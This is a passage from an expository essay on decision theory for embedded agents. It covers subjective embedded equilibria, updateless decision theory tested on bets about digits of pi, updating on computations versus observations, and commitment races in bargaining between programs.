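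- If all the players also start with the same beliefs, play approaches an equilibrium in which they agree on how others would behave if one of them acted differently. In a single prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of this kind, though it is never a Nash equilibrium.
- Suitable priors exist. One construction uses reflective oracles, and another uses a new device with a similar purpose, the reflective universal inductor.

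Without such a device, the agent's prior doesn't include the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that uses the standard prior over programs to predict its actions and observations together. That agent fails to learn some sequences designed by an adversary.

The theory has a more serious weakness when agents must learn their rewards from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this case any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Such untested beliefs kept the two Bayesians in their routines when they unknowingly played matching pennies. They acknowledge that treating one's own actions as evidence could make the problem worse, because an agent may believe that departing from its routine in any way is a sign that it lives in a terrible universe.

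This belief closely resembles "if I take the ten, I get nothing". If the agent is slightly uncertain about its own action, every conditional probability is defined, but those for actions it almost never takes may be badly wrong. The random experiments of Thompson sampling might reveal the mistake, but nobody has yet adapted the method to these agents.

In this more general setting, ordinary Bayesian agents can reach the same outcomes. One that wrongly believes its move *causes* the other player to copy it will cooperate as long as it holds that belief. According to the paper, this belief is harder to justify than a belief in similar programs, which seems right, but an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart from their play.

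Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents achieve much of what functional decision theory aims for without logical counterfactuals. Their formalism does use only conditional probabilities, but the answers that logical counterfactuals would have provided now depend on the prior. In the limit where an agent becomes certain of its action, the paper fills in the undefined probabilities by following a sequence of less certain beliefs, much like assuming that the agent sometimes slips and making the slips rarer and rarer. Two such sequences can give the same predictions about everything that happens but different ones about what the other player would have done if the agent had acted differently.

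### A bet on a digit of pi

A separate puzzle is whether a reasoner should always act on what it has computed. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong about how people behave picks a distant digit of pi and offers a deal. If the digit is odd, he asks for $100. If it is even, he pays $10,000, but only to people who would have paid the $100 if it had been odd. The reasoner computes the digit and finds that it is odd, so the predictor asks for the $100.

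Before the computation, odd and even were equally likely, so a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. After the computation, paying loses $100.

The case for updating is that the digit could never have been even. One can describe a consistent world in which a coin landed the other way, but a world in which that digit of pi is even contradicts itself, and it is hard to say what the predictor would have done there. The reasoner earlier assigned 50% because they did not know whether the digit was even, and they now know it is odd.

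The case for refusing to update starts from the same 50%. Someone who hadn't yet computed the digit would sign a contract to pay, so a reasoner who later refuses disagrees with its earlier self. If the predictor offers the deal on a thousand different digits, about half will be even. A reasoner who always pays can expect to gain about $4.95 million, and one who always refuses gains nothing. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, generalises this. An updateless reasoner does whatever it would have committed itself to doing at some earlier time, without needing a contract. It still learns that the digit is odd, and its planned actions may depend on such facts, but it evaluates the plan using its earlier probabilities.

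That works well with a thousand separate digits, but *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a harder test, in which the predictor uses a coin and comes back every week to ask for more money based on the same toss. Each new request is as good a deal as the first by the original probabilities. A strictly updateless reasoner who pays $100 a week has lost $52,000 after ten years and has no prospect of winning anything back.

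### Mistakes that last forever

An early error about mathematics can cost a program more than an unlucky coin flip. Suppose a young program gives a 1% probability to a false arithmetical claim. It also believes that a predictor would give it $1 million if the claim were true, provided that it would pay $100 if the claim were false. By those beliefs, the policy of paying has an expected value of $10,000 − $99, or $9,901. When the program later proves the claim false, it pays, because that is the case in which it planned to pay. It keeps paying each time the predictor asks, however much more mathematics it learns.

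*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes the general objection that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs if it doesn't capture something about reality. Ordinary Bayesians with reasonable priors tend to correct their mistakes as evidence arrives, but an updateless reasoner may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. There is also no agreement on how early the commitments should start. In the strongest version, the reasoner chooses them from a standpoint before its own creation, when it would have known nothing about the universe.

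Defenders of updatelessness can reply that a bad prior can hurt any reasoner. An ordinary Bayesian who is convinced that a god will reward her after death for not eating apples may never eat one. This reply is fair for beliefs that evidence can't change, but it doesn't help with arithmetic, where a reasoner can learn of its mistake from a proof and a strictly updateless one still pays.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

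A middle position is to update on everything one computes but not on what one observes. A reasoner who did this would pay if the predictor had tossed a coin, but not if he had used a digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it could still cooperate with near-copies and with people who predict it well. It would lose money on bets about digits of pi, but few people expect to be offered many such bets.

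Critics answer that similar situations may be common in bargaining. Suppose two programs have to divide $10 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. If one program commits to demanding $9 before working out what the other will do, the other will settle for $1 if it works this out and updates on it. If both commit early to demanding $9, both get nothing. Updating on computations therefore makes a program easier to exploit, but if programs refuse to update, they may race to commit before either has thought about the consequences.

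The boundary between observation and computation is also blurred. Someone who reads an answer on a calculator is making an observation, but also learns the result of a computation. A designer could avoid this ambiguity by counting as computation only the calculations that the program performs internally. Two identical programs might then treat the same digit differently because one had computed it and the other had looked it up.

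*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests applying evidential decision theory to policies instead. The reasoner uses everything it knows now, including its mathematics, to choose commitments for the future. It could commit to paying on digits it hasn't computed yet, which would earn most of the $4.95 million if it committed before the predictor made his predictions. It wouldn't pay on a digit it already knew to be odd when it committed. This seems the best of these options for a reasoner whose early beliefs are unreliable, because it can check its mathematics before committing.

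The essay's author admits that the proposal isn't a tidy theory. A reasoner that follows it may rewrite itself so that it no longer follows evidential decision theory, then rewrite itself again, with results that are hard to predict. If it can do this as soon as it is created, it may commit itself while it still knows almost nothing, and the old problem returns. The author advises against giving a new agent the means to modify itself unless someone can safely undo the changes and restart it.
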